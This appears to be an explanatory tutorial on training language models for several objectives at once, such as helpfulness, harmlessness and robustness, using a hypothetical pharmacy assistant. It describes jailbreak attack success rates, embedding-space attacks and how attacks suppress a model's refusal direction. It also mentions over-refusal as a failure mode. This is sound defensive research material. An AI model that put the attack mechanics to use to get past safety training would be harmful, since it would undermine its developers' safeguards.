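With the reference point at zero, the second set scores higher because D gets credit for its robustness at every accuracy up to 78%, including levels that no pharmacy would accept. Moving the reference point to 75% accuracy reduces that range to 3 points, and the first set scores higher.

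The last row keeps that reference point but measures robustness as 1 divided by the attack success rate. On this scale, D scores 33.3 and B scores 8.3, and the second set again has the larger area. Changing both measures from fractions to percentages would not change the ranking, because it would multiply every area by 10,000. The ranking can change when the new scale stretches some differences more than others.

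A team that reports hypervolume should therefore fix the scales and the reference point before it sees any results. Setting the reference point at the required limits is defensible, because a system that breaks either limit then adds nothing. With the pharmacy's floor of 85% accuracy and its limit of 15% on attack success, only B would add any area. But a method can also get a higher hypervolume by offering many systems, even though the pharmacy will deploy only one, so the report should include each system's results too.

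### The minimum report

A reviewer should be able to tell from the report what the team tested, how hard the attackers tried and how uncertain each figure is. Nguyen and colleagues recommend an explicit definition of success, equal numbers of answers for the attacks under comparison, a validated grader and the failure rate over repeated tries. For the pharmacy's candidate C, a minimum report might contain these invented entries:

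| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version and date, with the instructions, filters and account rules that customers will meet |
| Task accuracy | 86% of 2,000 unseen questions, ±1.5 points, marked by pharmacists |
| Language gap | 2 points, ±3, with 1,000 translated questions in each group |
| Attacker | Knows the defences, sees only final answers, adapts after each of ten tries |
| Attack success rate | 4% after one try and 15% after ten, on 400 forbidden requests; the ten-try figure is ±3.5 points, so the test does not establish that C meets the 15% limit |
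| Attack effort | Queries, time, computing and software settings |
| Grader | Definition of success, precision and recall on 500 human-labelled answers from this test |
| Over-refusal | 1.8% of 2,000 legitimate requests, with results by task and language, and the refusal rate on matched harmful requests |
| Harmful answers | None in 3,000 ordinary conversations, so a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
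| Long conversations | Harmful answers to the same request at turn 1 and turn 10 |
| Comparison | The same tests on the previous version, including any result that got worse |

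## Training a model on several objectives at once

If none of the pharmacy's candidates meets every limit, the team has to train a better one. Preference training like InstructGPT's trains a model to maximise a single reward, so the team must decide how to include several objectives in that reward. The simplest method adds them up with weights chosen in advance. Other methods adjust the balance during training, make changes intended to improve every objective, or produce a range of models to choose from.

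### Weighted rewards

In weighted-reward training, the team builds a separate reward model for each objective and trains the assistant on

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*r*ₘ.

The rest of the procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes this the easiest method to set up. The team chooses the weights before training and sees their effect only afterwards, so if it dislikes the result, it has to change the weights and train again. Trying every combination in steps of 10% takes 11 training runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

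Even 286 runs may miss a good compromise, because optimising a weighted sum cannot find models in a dent (a non-convex region) of the Pareto front. Very different models from two similar sets of weights may indicate a dent. The team also has to put the scores on comparable scales before adding them.

Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University tested how sensitive the result is to the weight on harmfulness in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and trained it to maximise helpfulness minus *ν* times harmfulness, with *ν* set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared the answers with those of the original model. The two lowest and three highest settings improved one objective at the expense of the other. Settings of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but both did worse than the paper's proposed method, which adjusts the weight during training.

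### Safe RLHF: a penalty that adjusts itself

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. It relies on crowdworkers, who first mark each answer as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference, which required each rater to decide how much harm was acceptable in a helpful answer.

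The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, *R*. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, *C*, whose training also uses the safe and unsafe labels, so that a score above 0 means harmful and a score below 0 means harmless. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues found that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

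maximise the average of *R*, subject to *J* ≤ 0, where *J* = (average of *C*) + *d*.

The number *d* sets how strict the limit is. With *d* = 3, for example, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

To handle the limit, the method uses a Lagrangian, a standard device that turns a limit into a penalty. Training maximises

(average of *R*) − *λJ*,

where the multiplier *λ* is the current price of harm. The algorithm alternates between improving the model at the current price and changing the price according to

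ln *λ*ₖ₊₁ = ln *λ*ₖ + *αλ*ₖ*J*ₖ,

where *α* controls how fast the price moves. When the average cost is too high, *J* is positive and *λ* rises. When the model meets the limit with room to spare, *J* is negative and *λ* falls. Because the rule changes the logarithm, *λ* never drops below zero. Suppose *λ* starts at 1 and *α* is 0.2:

| Update (invented) | *J* | *λ* before | Change in ln *λ* | *λ* after |
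|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 1.00 | +0.20 | 1.22 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 1.22 | +0.12 | 1.38 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 1.38 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

For example, a model could give two possible answers to a customer who asks for a dangerous dose. The first is helpful but harmful, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. The second is harmless but less helpful, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.6. Training favours the answer with the higher *R* − *λC*. At *λ* = 1.22, the harmful answer scores higher, by 1.78 to 1.73. At 1.38, the harmless one does, by 1.83 to 1.62. After the third update, *λ* is back at 1.17 and the harmful answer scores higher again, by 1.83 to 1.70. The customer's request is the same, but the model's average cost was below its limit, so training could favour helpfulness again.

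Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that made the current model fail and added them to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters who compared the two models rated the final one about 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

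Both measures improved greatly, but Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point by the standards of 2023, and a careful team could probably have improved it in several ways. The evaluation covered single questions, not conversations. It included some prompts that researchers had used to defeat earlier versions, but the list was fixed, so the evaluation did not test the model against an attacker who adapts.

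A team that copies the method has to set the limit in the cost model's units. Dai and colleagues set it at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Neither number translates directly into a rule such as 1 harmful answer in 1,000, so the pharmacy would have to train the model, count its harmful answers and adjust the limit. The cost model also correctly classified only about 85% of answers as safe or unsafe in the second and third rounds.

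The adjustable multiplier also has trouble with dents, because at any given moment training maximises a weighted sum. In the earlier example of a dent, a robustness floor of 0.5 selects the system in the middle. A multiplier would instead rise until training favoured the most robust system, then fall until it favoured the most accurate one. If the multiplier keeps swinging and the model's behaviour swings with it, a dent may be the cause. Averages over the whole run would hide the swings, so the team should plot the multiplier and the cost over time.

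### Testing the limit before release

An average cost measured on a sample may meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts, trains the model on the rest and releases it only if it passes a statistical test on the prompts it has not seen. With *m* unseen prompts, the model passes if

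average cost + *t* × (standard deviation)/√*m* ≤ limit,

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on how much risk of a wrong pass the team accepts. Suppose the limit is 0, the team accepts a 10% risk and tests 400 prompts, on which the costs have a standard deviation of 4. The added margin is then about 0.26. A model with an average cost of −0.30 passes, because its upper bound is −0.04. A model with an average of −0.20 fails, although its measured average is below the limit. The algorithm then returns "No Solution Found", and the team can keep its old model.

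To avoid frequent failures, HC-RLHF also trains against a stricter limit than the real one. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so training favours costs that are lower and less variable.

Chittepu and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, accepting a 10% risk that it would return a model that broke the limit. It never did. Zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, which is only just within the guarantee. Every candidate passed its test, so the trials did not show the test catching a bad model. On Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits tried and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers ran that comparison only once. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness in 55 of 100 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the split was 46 to 29.

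The guarantee covers one test of one candidate. If the pharmacy's team keeps retraining until a model passes, a bad model is more likely to pass by chance. If each test has a 10% chance of passing a model that breaks the limit, at least one such model would pass in ten independent tests 65% of the time. The team should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the accepted risk among them, or use fresh prompts and a stricter test for each retry.

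The guarantee also depends on the assumption that customers' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can break this assumption by rephrasing requests or sending kinds of request that were rare in training. Since the test uses the cost model's scores, a harmful answer that the cost model scores as harmless helps the language model pass.

### A penalty that stays fixed

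Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the moving multiplier because it makes training unstable and has to be tuned. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

(average of *R*) − *λ* max(*J*, 0),

with *λ* fixed from the start. A model inside the limit pays nothing, so it has no reason to become more cautious than the limit requires. A model outside the limit always pays at the same rate.

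A short argument gives the size of penalty needed. Let the rewards lie between 0 and *R*ₘₐₓ, and compare the model that maximises the penalised score with the best model that meets the limit. The second model pays no penalty, so the first can come out ahead only if its extra reward covers its penalty. Its extra reward is at most *R*ₘₐₓ. Its overshoot *J* is therefore at most *R*ₘₐₓ/*λ*. If rewards go up to 10 and the team accepts an overshoot of 0.1, a penalty of 100 is enough. (If rewards can be as low as −*R*ₘₐₓ, this argument needs twice the penalty, although the theorem in the paper states the same bound for that case.)

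The bound holds for a model that maximises the penalised score exactly, which real training only approximates. A very large penalty can outweigh helpfulness whenever the limit is broken. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate penalty that worked well in their experiments, rather than calculating one from the bound. Although the paper's title includes the word "certifiable", they state that their limit applies to the average, not to each answer.

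They also replaced the cost model, which may matter more than the penalty. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons that mark one of two answers as more harmful, even when both are harmless. Five answers to a question produce ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can lead the model to rate a harmless answer as unsafe. In one example, the older cost model rated a refusal to help obtain government secrets as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous". The new cost model learns only from the labels of 2,500 examples and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.

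On 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the new cost model marked 786 as safe, and experts agreed on 714 of those. The old one marked only 94 as safe, so it must have flagged more than 600 answers that the experts considered safe. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 85% that Dai and colleagues reported. The prompts were different and the two teams may have applied the threshold differently, which may explain the discrepancy. The pharmacy should therefore check any borrowed cost model on its own conversations before training against it.

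CS-RLHF was judged safer than Safe RLHF in two comparisons that included jailbreak prompts, but its lead was much smaller when people did the judging. On 120 jailbreak prompts that neither model had seen, the new cost model rated 106 of CS-RLHF's answers safe, against 22 of Safe RLHF's. The same cost model had been used to train CS-RLHF, so this comparison favoured it. When people compared answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they found CS-RLHF less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF less harmful in 455, with 40 ties. Since CS-RLHF changed both the penalty and the cost model, the team can't tell from these comparisons which change to copy.

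### Lower bounds on the secondary objectives

With more than two objectives, the team may want to maximise one and keep each of the others above a floor. MOPO, an algorithm in Akhil Agnihotri's doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, does this using human preferences. Each iteration computes its update directly from formulas, without a separate search for the right multiplier. Agnihotri criticises multiplier and penalty methods for oscillating and for complying weakly with limits. The thesis's experiments include phi-1.5, a small language model, on a helpful-assistant task and a task of summarising Reddit posts.

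The user still has to choose the floors, which have an advantage over weights because a team can discuss each one separately. The pharmacy could require raters to find the new assistant's answers clearer than the old one's in at least 60% of comparisons. However, such a floor only compares the new assistant with the old one. Suppose the old assistant gave harmful answers to 50% of a set of dangerous requests and the new one does so for 30%. The new assistant could win most comparisons on harmlessness and still be far from the limit of 1 harmful answer in 1,000. Floors based on preferences therefore suit qualities such as clarity or tone, which people can compare but which have no natural unit. For harm, the team also needs to count the harmful answers.

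Floors can also conflict with each other. If the team demands very short answers, complete safety advice and a friendly tone, there may be no model that can provide all three. The usual sign is that the model meets each floor for a while during training but never meets all of them together. Lowering one floor at a time will show which one causes the conflict.

### Directions that help both objectives

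The methods so far let a gain on one objective pay for a loss on another at some stage of training. Gradient methods try to avoid such losses step by step. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters, its internal weights, improves an objective fastest. Take a model with only two parameters, and let the gradients of its two objectives be

*g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−2, 1).

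A small step in direction *d* changes an objective in proportion to the inner product of *d* with that objective's gradient. The average of the two gradients, *g*₁ and *g*₂, is (−0.5, 0.5). Its inner product is −0.5 with *g*₁ and 1.5 with *g*₂, so a small step in this direction worsens the first objective and improves the second.

To find a step that helps both, the algorithm mixes the gradients with a different weight *w*:

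*d* = *wg*₁ + (1 − *w*)*g*₂,

and chooses the *w* between 0 and 1 that makes *d* as short as possible. At the shortest point, changing *w* slightly leaves the length of *d* unchanged, which requires

*d* · (*g*₁ − *g*₂) = 0, or *d* · *g*₁ = *d* · *g*₂.

The step therefore helps both objectives equally. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*g*₂ − *g*₁) · *g*₂ / ‖*g*₁ − *g*₂‖² = 7/10.

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the direction is (0.1, 0.3). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.1, so both objectives improve. If the formula gives a *w* below 0 or above 1, the direction is the shorter gradient, and following it does not harm the other objective.

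If *g*₂ were (−2, 0), the two gradients would point in opposite directions. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would then give (0, 0), and the algorithm would stop. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary, meaning that no small step improves every objective. It may not lie on the Pareto front, because a much larger change might still improve both objectives. Different runs can also stop at very different points. One may produce a cautious assistant and another a reckless one, and the rule includes no criterion for choosing between them.

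Protecting both objectives also makes the method slow. The plain average would have improved the second objective by 1.5 per unit of step, but the protected direction improves it by only 0.1. The result also depends on the units. If the team multiplies the second score by ten without changing what it measures, the rule still gives both objectives equal gains in the new units, but in the original units the first objective gains ten times as much as the second. Fixing the scales in advance therefore matters as much here as it does for weighted sums.

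### Making the calculation affordable

Large models have billions of parameters, so comparing complete gradients for every objective takes a lot of memory and time. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes a shortcut called PAMA. In reinforcement learning, an answer's advantage is how much better it scores than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses each objective's weight by comparing the advantages instead of the gradients. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, this reduces the work of choosing weights from about a trillion operations to about ten, though the model still needs its ordinary training step.

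For a single answer, the formula sets negative advantages to 0 and gives all the weight to the smallest result. If an answer's advantages are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, training encourages it with a strength of 0.3. If they are 2 and −1, the −1 becomes 0 and training does not encourage the answer at all. Training therefore encourages only answers that do better than expected on every objective, which is close to the max-min rule for combining scores. An answer that is bad on every objective produces no direct correction, because its advantages have all become 0.

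He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion and Llama 2 with 7 billion, using rewards such as harmlessness, humour, positive sentiment and length. They ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. In one test, they trained the smallest model to write long, positive text based on film reviews. Over eight trials, PAMA did better on both measures than a fixed weighted sum, which did not balance them well. An earlier gradient method did no better than the weighted sum. Success with sentiment and length is weak evidence that PAMA would work for medical accuracy and resistance to attack, which conflict in different ways and are much harder to score.

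### Keeping the user's priorities

The shortest-direction rule doesn't account for which objective matters more to the user. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to let users set priorities while still protecting against conflict between objectives. Their method, RACO, needs no reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each objective has its own preferences, so raters may prefer one answer for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, which pulls the model in opposite directions.

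RACO starts from the gradient that the user's weights imply, *g*₀ = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂. It then adds a correction,

*G* = *g*₀ + *c*‖*g*₀‖*u*,

where *u* is a direction of length 1 that favours the objective in danger of losing, and *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the correction may be. In high-dimensional models, this correction can be noisy and can shift training towards an objective the user cares little about. RACO therefore clips it: when it mixes the gradients to form *u*, no objective may have a larger coefficient than its weight.

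The earlier gradients show what clipping can do. Let the user give 80% of the weight to the first objective and 20% to the second, with *c* = 0.8:

| Direction | Step | Effect on first objective | Effect on second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's weights alone | (0.40, 0.20) | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| With the correction, unclipped | (0.15, 0.46) | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| With the clipped correction | (0.57, 0.51) | +0.57 | −0.63 |

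The unclipped correction protects both objectives. Clipping restores the user's priority, but the second objective loses slightly more than it would have without correction. If the second objective were harmlessness, the team might not want this, because a low weight would have removed the protection it expected from a "conflict-averse" method.

The theory is consistent with this example. Chen and colleagues prove that RACO's training approaches points where the weighted sum of the losses has stopped improving, and that clipping can make this sum improve faster when there are two objectives. They do not prove that every step helps each objective. Weighted training could also reach such points, but where there are many, RACO's different path may lead to a better one. In experiments with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 on summarisation and safety, they report consistently better trade-offs than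 earlier methods. For the pharmacy, RACO's main practical attraction is that it can train on stored comparisons, without a reward model or newly generated answers.

Gradient methods calculate each step from a small batch of examples, and a step that helps both objectives on that batch may harm one of them on other examples. A team using any of these methods should therefore track each objective on unseen questions. If the update that protects both objectives is often close to zero while scores on unseen questions stay poor, training has stalled.

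### One model with adjustable priorities

A team can train one model that takes the weights as an input, instead of training a separate model for each weight setting. For each training example, the software picks a set of weights, gives them to the model with the question, and uses the same weights to score the answer. Over many examples, the model learns how its answers should change with the weights. The model that Lee and colleagues trained to supply any point on the front is of this kind.

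After one training run, the pharmacy could ask the model for short, technical answers on the staff website and fuller explanations for the public. Before training, the team still has to choose which weights to train the model with. If harmlessness rarely gets a high weight in training, the model may respond badly when someone later gives it one. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on RACO, criticise such methods for not guaranteeing that training converges or reaches the Pareto front.

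The team can test the control by trying a range of settings. Suppose it raises the weight on harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8, and the rate of harmful answers falls from 4% to 1% and then rises to 1.5%. If that increase persists on a larger test, the control is unreliable at the top of its range. The team can also compare a few settings with models trained separately for them, to measure how much quality it loses by using one model for all. If the training score is a weighted sum, compromises that lie in a dent in the trade-off curve are again hard to reach.

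An adjustable model creates a security risk because someone who can lower the weight on harmlessness can make the assistant more dangerous. The pharmacy's software should set the weights, keep them separate from the customer's text, and limit their range. The team should test the worst setting in that range as if it were a separate system.

### Evolving a population of models

Evolutionary training keeps a population of models and improves it by selection. It suits accuracy and fairness because a fairness gap, such as the difference in accuracy between English and Polish, is calculated over a whole set of answers and often has no convenient gradient. The algorithm only needs to measure each model's accuracy and fairness. It discards models that others dominate, produces new ones by changing or combining the survivors, and repeats.

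Suppose the pharmacy starts with these four versions:

| Version (invented) | Accuracy | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|
| P | 92% | 11 points |
| Q | 89% | 5 points |
| R | 88% | 7 points |
| S | 84% | 2 points |

Q dominates R, so the algorithm drops R and makes new versions from the other three. If a new version reaches 90% accuracy with a gap of 5 points, it replaces Q. P and S survive because P is the most accurate and S has the smallest gap. The team gets several compromises without first setting a weight on fairness. Because the algorithm selects by dominance rather than by a weighted sum, it can keep a system that lies where the trade-off curve bends inward.

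The method needs many evaluations. A population of 20 models over 30 generations requires 600, and usually some training for each model. This is practical for small classifiers, but for a large language model the team would have to restrict the search, for example to a small set of added parameters with the rest fixed.

With so many comparisons, some models can also score well by luck. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and each answers its own sample of 500 questions, the best will score about 92.5% on average. The algorithm may keep that model for a strength it doesn't have, so the team should test the final population on new questions before choosing a model. If the models in the population have become nearly identical, that is also a warning sign, because they no longer offer different compromises.

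### Limits that hold only on average

Most of these methods evaluate a model by its average score over the training prompts. Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF and CS-RLHF limit an average cost, the gradient methods average over batches, and weighted-reward methods set no limit. An attacker can look for prompts on which the model does much worse than average.

Suppose the limit on average cost is 0 and the training set has 1,000 prompts. On 990 ordinary ones the assistant's cost is −3, which is comfortably harmless. On the other 10, which are jailbreaks, the cost is +8, so every attack succeeds. The average is

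(990 × −3 + 10 × 8)/1,000 = −2.89.

The assistant meets its limit easily, since the average would rise above 0 only if successful attacks made up more than 27% of the prompts. With an adjustable multiplier, the penalty for harm would even fall, and training would shift toward helpfulness. But an attacker can send only jailbreaks, and the assistant fails on all of them.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and found it in practice. After they trained Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average cost on test prompts was −6.92, below the limit of 0, but only 76.74% of its answers individually met that limit. In another experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already acceptable, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training against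 the average did not make it safer.

Their alternative, RePO, stops harmless answers from compensating for harmful ones by replacing each cost *C* with max(*C*, 0). In the example above, the average becomes 10 × 8/1,000 = 0.08, which is above 0, so the penalty keeps rising. RePO trains only for helpfulness on answers that are already safe, and applies the penalty to the rest. The penalty never falls, but it has a ceiling.

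| Model and training | Average cost | Answers within the limit, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF by both judges. Its average helpfulness also rose slightly in both models, while Safe RLHF's fell. The last two columns differ a great deal. The cost model that scored the answers had also guided the training, and GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so Peng and colleagues' figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the judge and how much from the prompts. Even by the more lenient judge, 8.54% of RePO's answers on Llama3.2-3B were over the limit.

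RePO is also limited to penalising failures that occur in training. A jailbreak left out of training adds nothing to the average cost, whether or not the costs are rectified. The pharmacy therefore has to search for such inputs while training the model, which is the purpose of adversarial training.

### Which method suits which situation

For the pharmacy's first attempt, constrained training fits best because the team has already written most of its ethical requirements as limits. The team could use RePO's rectified cost during training and HC-RLHF's test on unseen prompts before release. No study described here has tested that combination, so the team should also train one or two models with weighted rewards for comparison. If one of those models meets the same limits with equal accuracy, the more complex constrained setup isn't worth maintaining.

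| Family | Situation it suits | Choice left to the team | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards | Two or three objectives and cheap training runs | A weight for each objective | Neighbouring weights give very different models |
| Adjustable penalty (Safe RLHF) | One main objective and a limit on average harm | The limit and the speed of adjustment | The penalty and the harm rate keep swinging |
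| High-confidence limit (HC-RLHF) | A release decision that needs statistical support | The accepted risk and the number of unseen prompts | Repeated attempts until a model passes |
| Fixed penalty (CS-RLHF) | A limit is clear, but an adjustable penalty is unstable | The size of the penalty | The model stays over the limit, or becomes needlessly cautious |
| Rectified cost (RePO) | Safe answers must not offset harmful ones | The ceiling on the penalty | The cost model approves answers that people call harmful |
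| Floors on preferences (MOPO) | Several secondary qualities without natural units | A floor for each quality | Training never meets all the floors together |
| Conflict-aware gradients (PAMA, RACO) | Objectives pull against each other during training | Scales for PAMA; weights and correction strength for RACO | Progress stalls, or a low-weight objective keeps losing |
| Preference-conditioned model | Different users need different balances | The range of weights in training and in use | Raising a weight does not improve its objective |
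| Evolutionary training | Small models and measures without gradients, such as fairness gaps | Population size and number of generations | Winners do worse on new questions |

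## Training against an attacker without losing usefulness

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns, instead of relying on a fixed list of harmful prompts. At each step, the training procedure searches for the disturbance that best breaks down the model's refusal of a harmful request, then adjusts the model to refuse despite it. The easiest way to succeed at this is to refuse everything, so developers add a second loss (a number that training tries to lower) that falls when the model answers ordinary requests well.

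### A search inside a training run

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard two-level form:

minimise over *θ* the average of [max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)].

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for an input, *y* for the right answer and *δ* for a disturbance from some permitted set. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. The search for the worst disturbance has to start again after each update, because the one that was worst for the old weights may not be worst for the new ones.

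An attacker on a language model usually wants one particular harmful answer, so the inner search looks for the *δ* that makes that answer most likely. The outer update then lowers the average of

*α* × [−ln *p*(safe | *x* + *δ*) + ln *p*(harmful | *x* + *δ*)] − ln *p*(good | *u*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer and *u* is an ordinary request. The first term, the "toward" loss, falls as a refusal becomes more likely. The second, the "away" loss, falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The last is the utility loss, which protects usefulness.

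The weight *α* sets how much a reduction in the bracketed term counts against a rise in the utility loss, as λ does in TRADES for image classifiers. Suppose an update lowers the bracketed term by 1 but raises the utility loss by 0.4. When *α* is 0.5, the total changes by −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the update is favoured. When *α* is 0.1, the total rises by 0.3, so the update is discouraged.

### Why the search rarely uses text

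Text is made of separate pieces called tokens, which cannot be changed by a small amount the way 0.50 can be changed to 0.51. A search over sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possibilities. But a model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A search can adjust these numbers gradually, using the gradient to find the most damaging direction.

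R2D2, an earlier method that searches for attacks in text, needed 299 times as much computation as the embedding method of Xhonneux and colleagues. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) counted 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes through the model per training step for R2D2, and 11 of each for the embedding method.

Training on embedding disturbances saves computation but covers fewer attacks. The disturbed embeddings usually match no real text, and they stay close to the original request. Lengthening the message, switching language or spreading the request over several turns changes the embeddings much more. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that, for models that score or rank text, training on embedding disturbances or automatically chosen token changes did not reliably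 help against inserted content, and stronger training sometimes made things worse. Training reward models on inserted content protected them against token swaps better than embedding training did. MixAT adds some text attacks to the embedding search, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its running time is similar.

### Continuous adversarial training and ER-CAT

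The embedding method is called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied CAT and their refinement of it, ER-CAT, to six models. Each training step used 8 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and 56 ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection. The search took 10 steps per harmful request, and the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that." Training lasted 60 steps, so it used only 480 harmful examples. CAT took between 13 and 17 minutes on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

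Part of the loss needs a brake. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the away loss by 4.6, as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, although the practical gain is far smaller. Training could therefore go on damaging the model to suppress an answer it would almost never give. CAT sets a cut-off *c* for the toward and away losses. Once a loss *L* falls below *c*, training replaces it with

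0.999*c* + 0.001*L*,

so that lowering it further earns only a thousandth as much. (Both papers print the inequality the other way round, which would contradict the stated purpose, so anyone copying the formula should check it.)

Xhonneux and colleagues set the cut-offs at 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. Fu and Wang found that these settings badly reduced usefulness, and relaxed them to 1 and −3. If the losses refer to whole answers, the new away cut-off means that training eases off when the harmful answer's probability falls to 5% instead of 0.7%. With the looser settings, one model's usefulness score rose from 23.6% to 36.7%, but another's fell from 52.5% to 45.7%.

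ER-CAT adds a third term, which comes from a theorem about a simplified model with an embedding matrix. The matrix's singular values, *σ*, measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The theorem puts an upper bound on the error under attack, and the bound grows with

Σ*σᵢ*⁴ / (*σ*ₘᵢₙ⁴ + *ε*⁴),

where *ε* is the largest disturbance allowed in training. A larger *ε* lowers the bound, which offers one explanation of why training on embeddings helps against text. Very uneven singular values raise it. With *ε* close to 0, values of 1, 2 and 6 give a ratio of 1,313, while 2, 3 and 4 give about 22. ER-CAT therefore penalises *β* times the sum of squared differences from the mean, which is 14 for the first set and 2 for the second. The proof covers a linear model on regression problems, so it motivates the penalty without guaranteeing that it works in a chatbot.

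In the table, attack success is the average over six kinds of attack, 100 harmful requests and five tries with each attack prompt. Usefulness is a length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to an older OpenAI model's, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Attack success: before | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: before | CAT | ER-CAT |
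|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Every model lost some usefulness, but the amount varied widely. With ER-CAT, Vicuna's win rate fell by 12 points and attack success fell by 49, while Llama-3.1's win rate fell by 56 points and attack success fell by only 18. Mistral with CAT became very robust, but the judge preferred the old OpenAI model's answers about five times out of six.

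On these averages, ER-CAT does not beat CAT on both usefulness and robustness for any model, although Fu and Wang conclude that it gives a better balance. It is more useful but less robust on Vicuna and Mistral, and more robust but less useful on Llama-2 and Qwen. CAT is clearly better on Llama-3.1. ER-CAT used *α* = 0.1 and CAT used *α* = 0.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new term. The lower *α* alone could explain the results on Vicuna and Mistral, but it is a less likely explanation for Llama-2, where robustness improved.

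The defence looks weaker when results are counted per request rather than per try. Against Vicuna with CAT, an automatic text search succeeded on 12.6% of individual tries, but at least one of five tries succeeded on 31% of requests. If the tries had been independent, that second figure would have been 49%, so the successes were concentrated on certain requests. With 100 requests, the 31% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so ER-CAT's 34% is indistinguishable from it.

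### Three ways to avoid the embedding search

ReFAT, a method Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the search with a single calculation. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. ReFAT averages the activations over harmful requests and subtracts their average over harmless ones, which gives a direction called the refusal feature. Four kinds of attack moved activations against this direction, and restoring the feature made the attacks largely ineffective. ReFAT therefore removes the feature during part of the training on harmful requests, so that the model learns to refuse without it. It recalculates the direction every four steps, which adds an average of half a forward pass per step.

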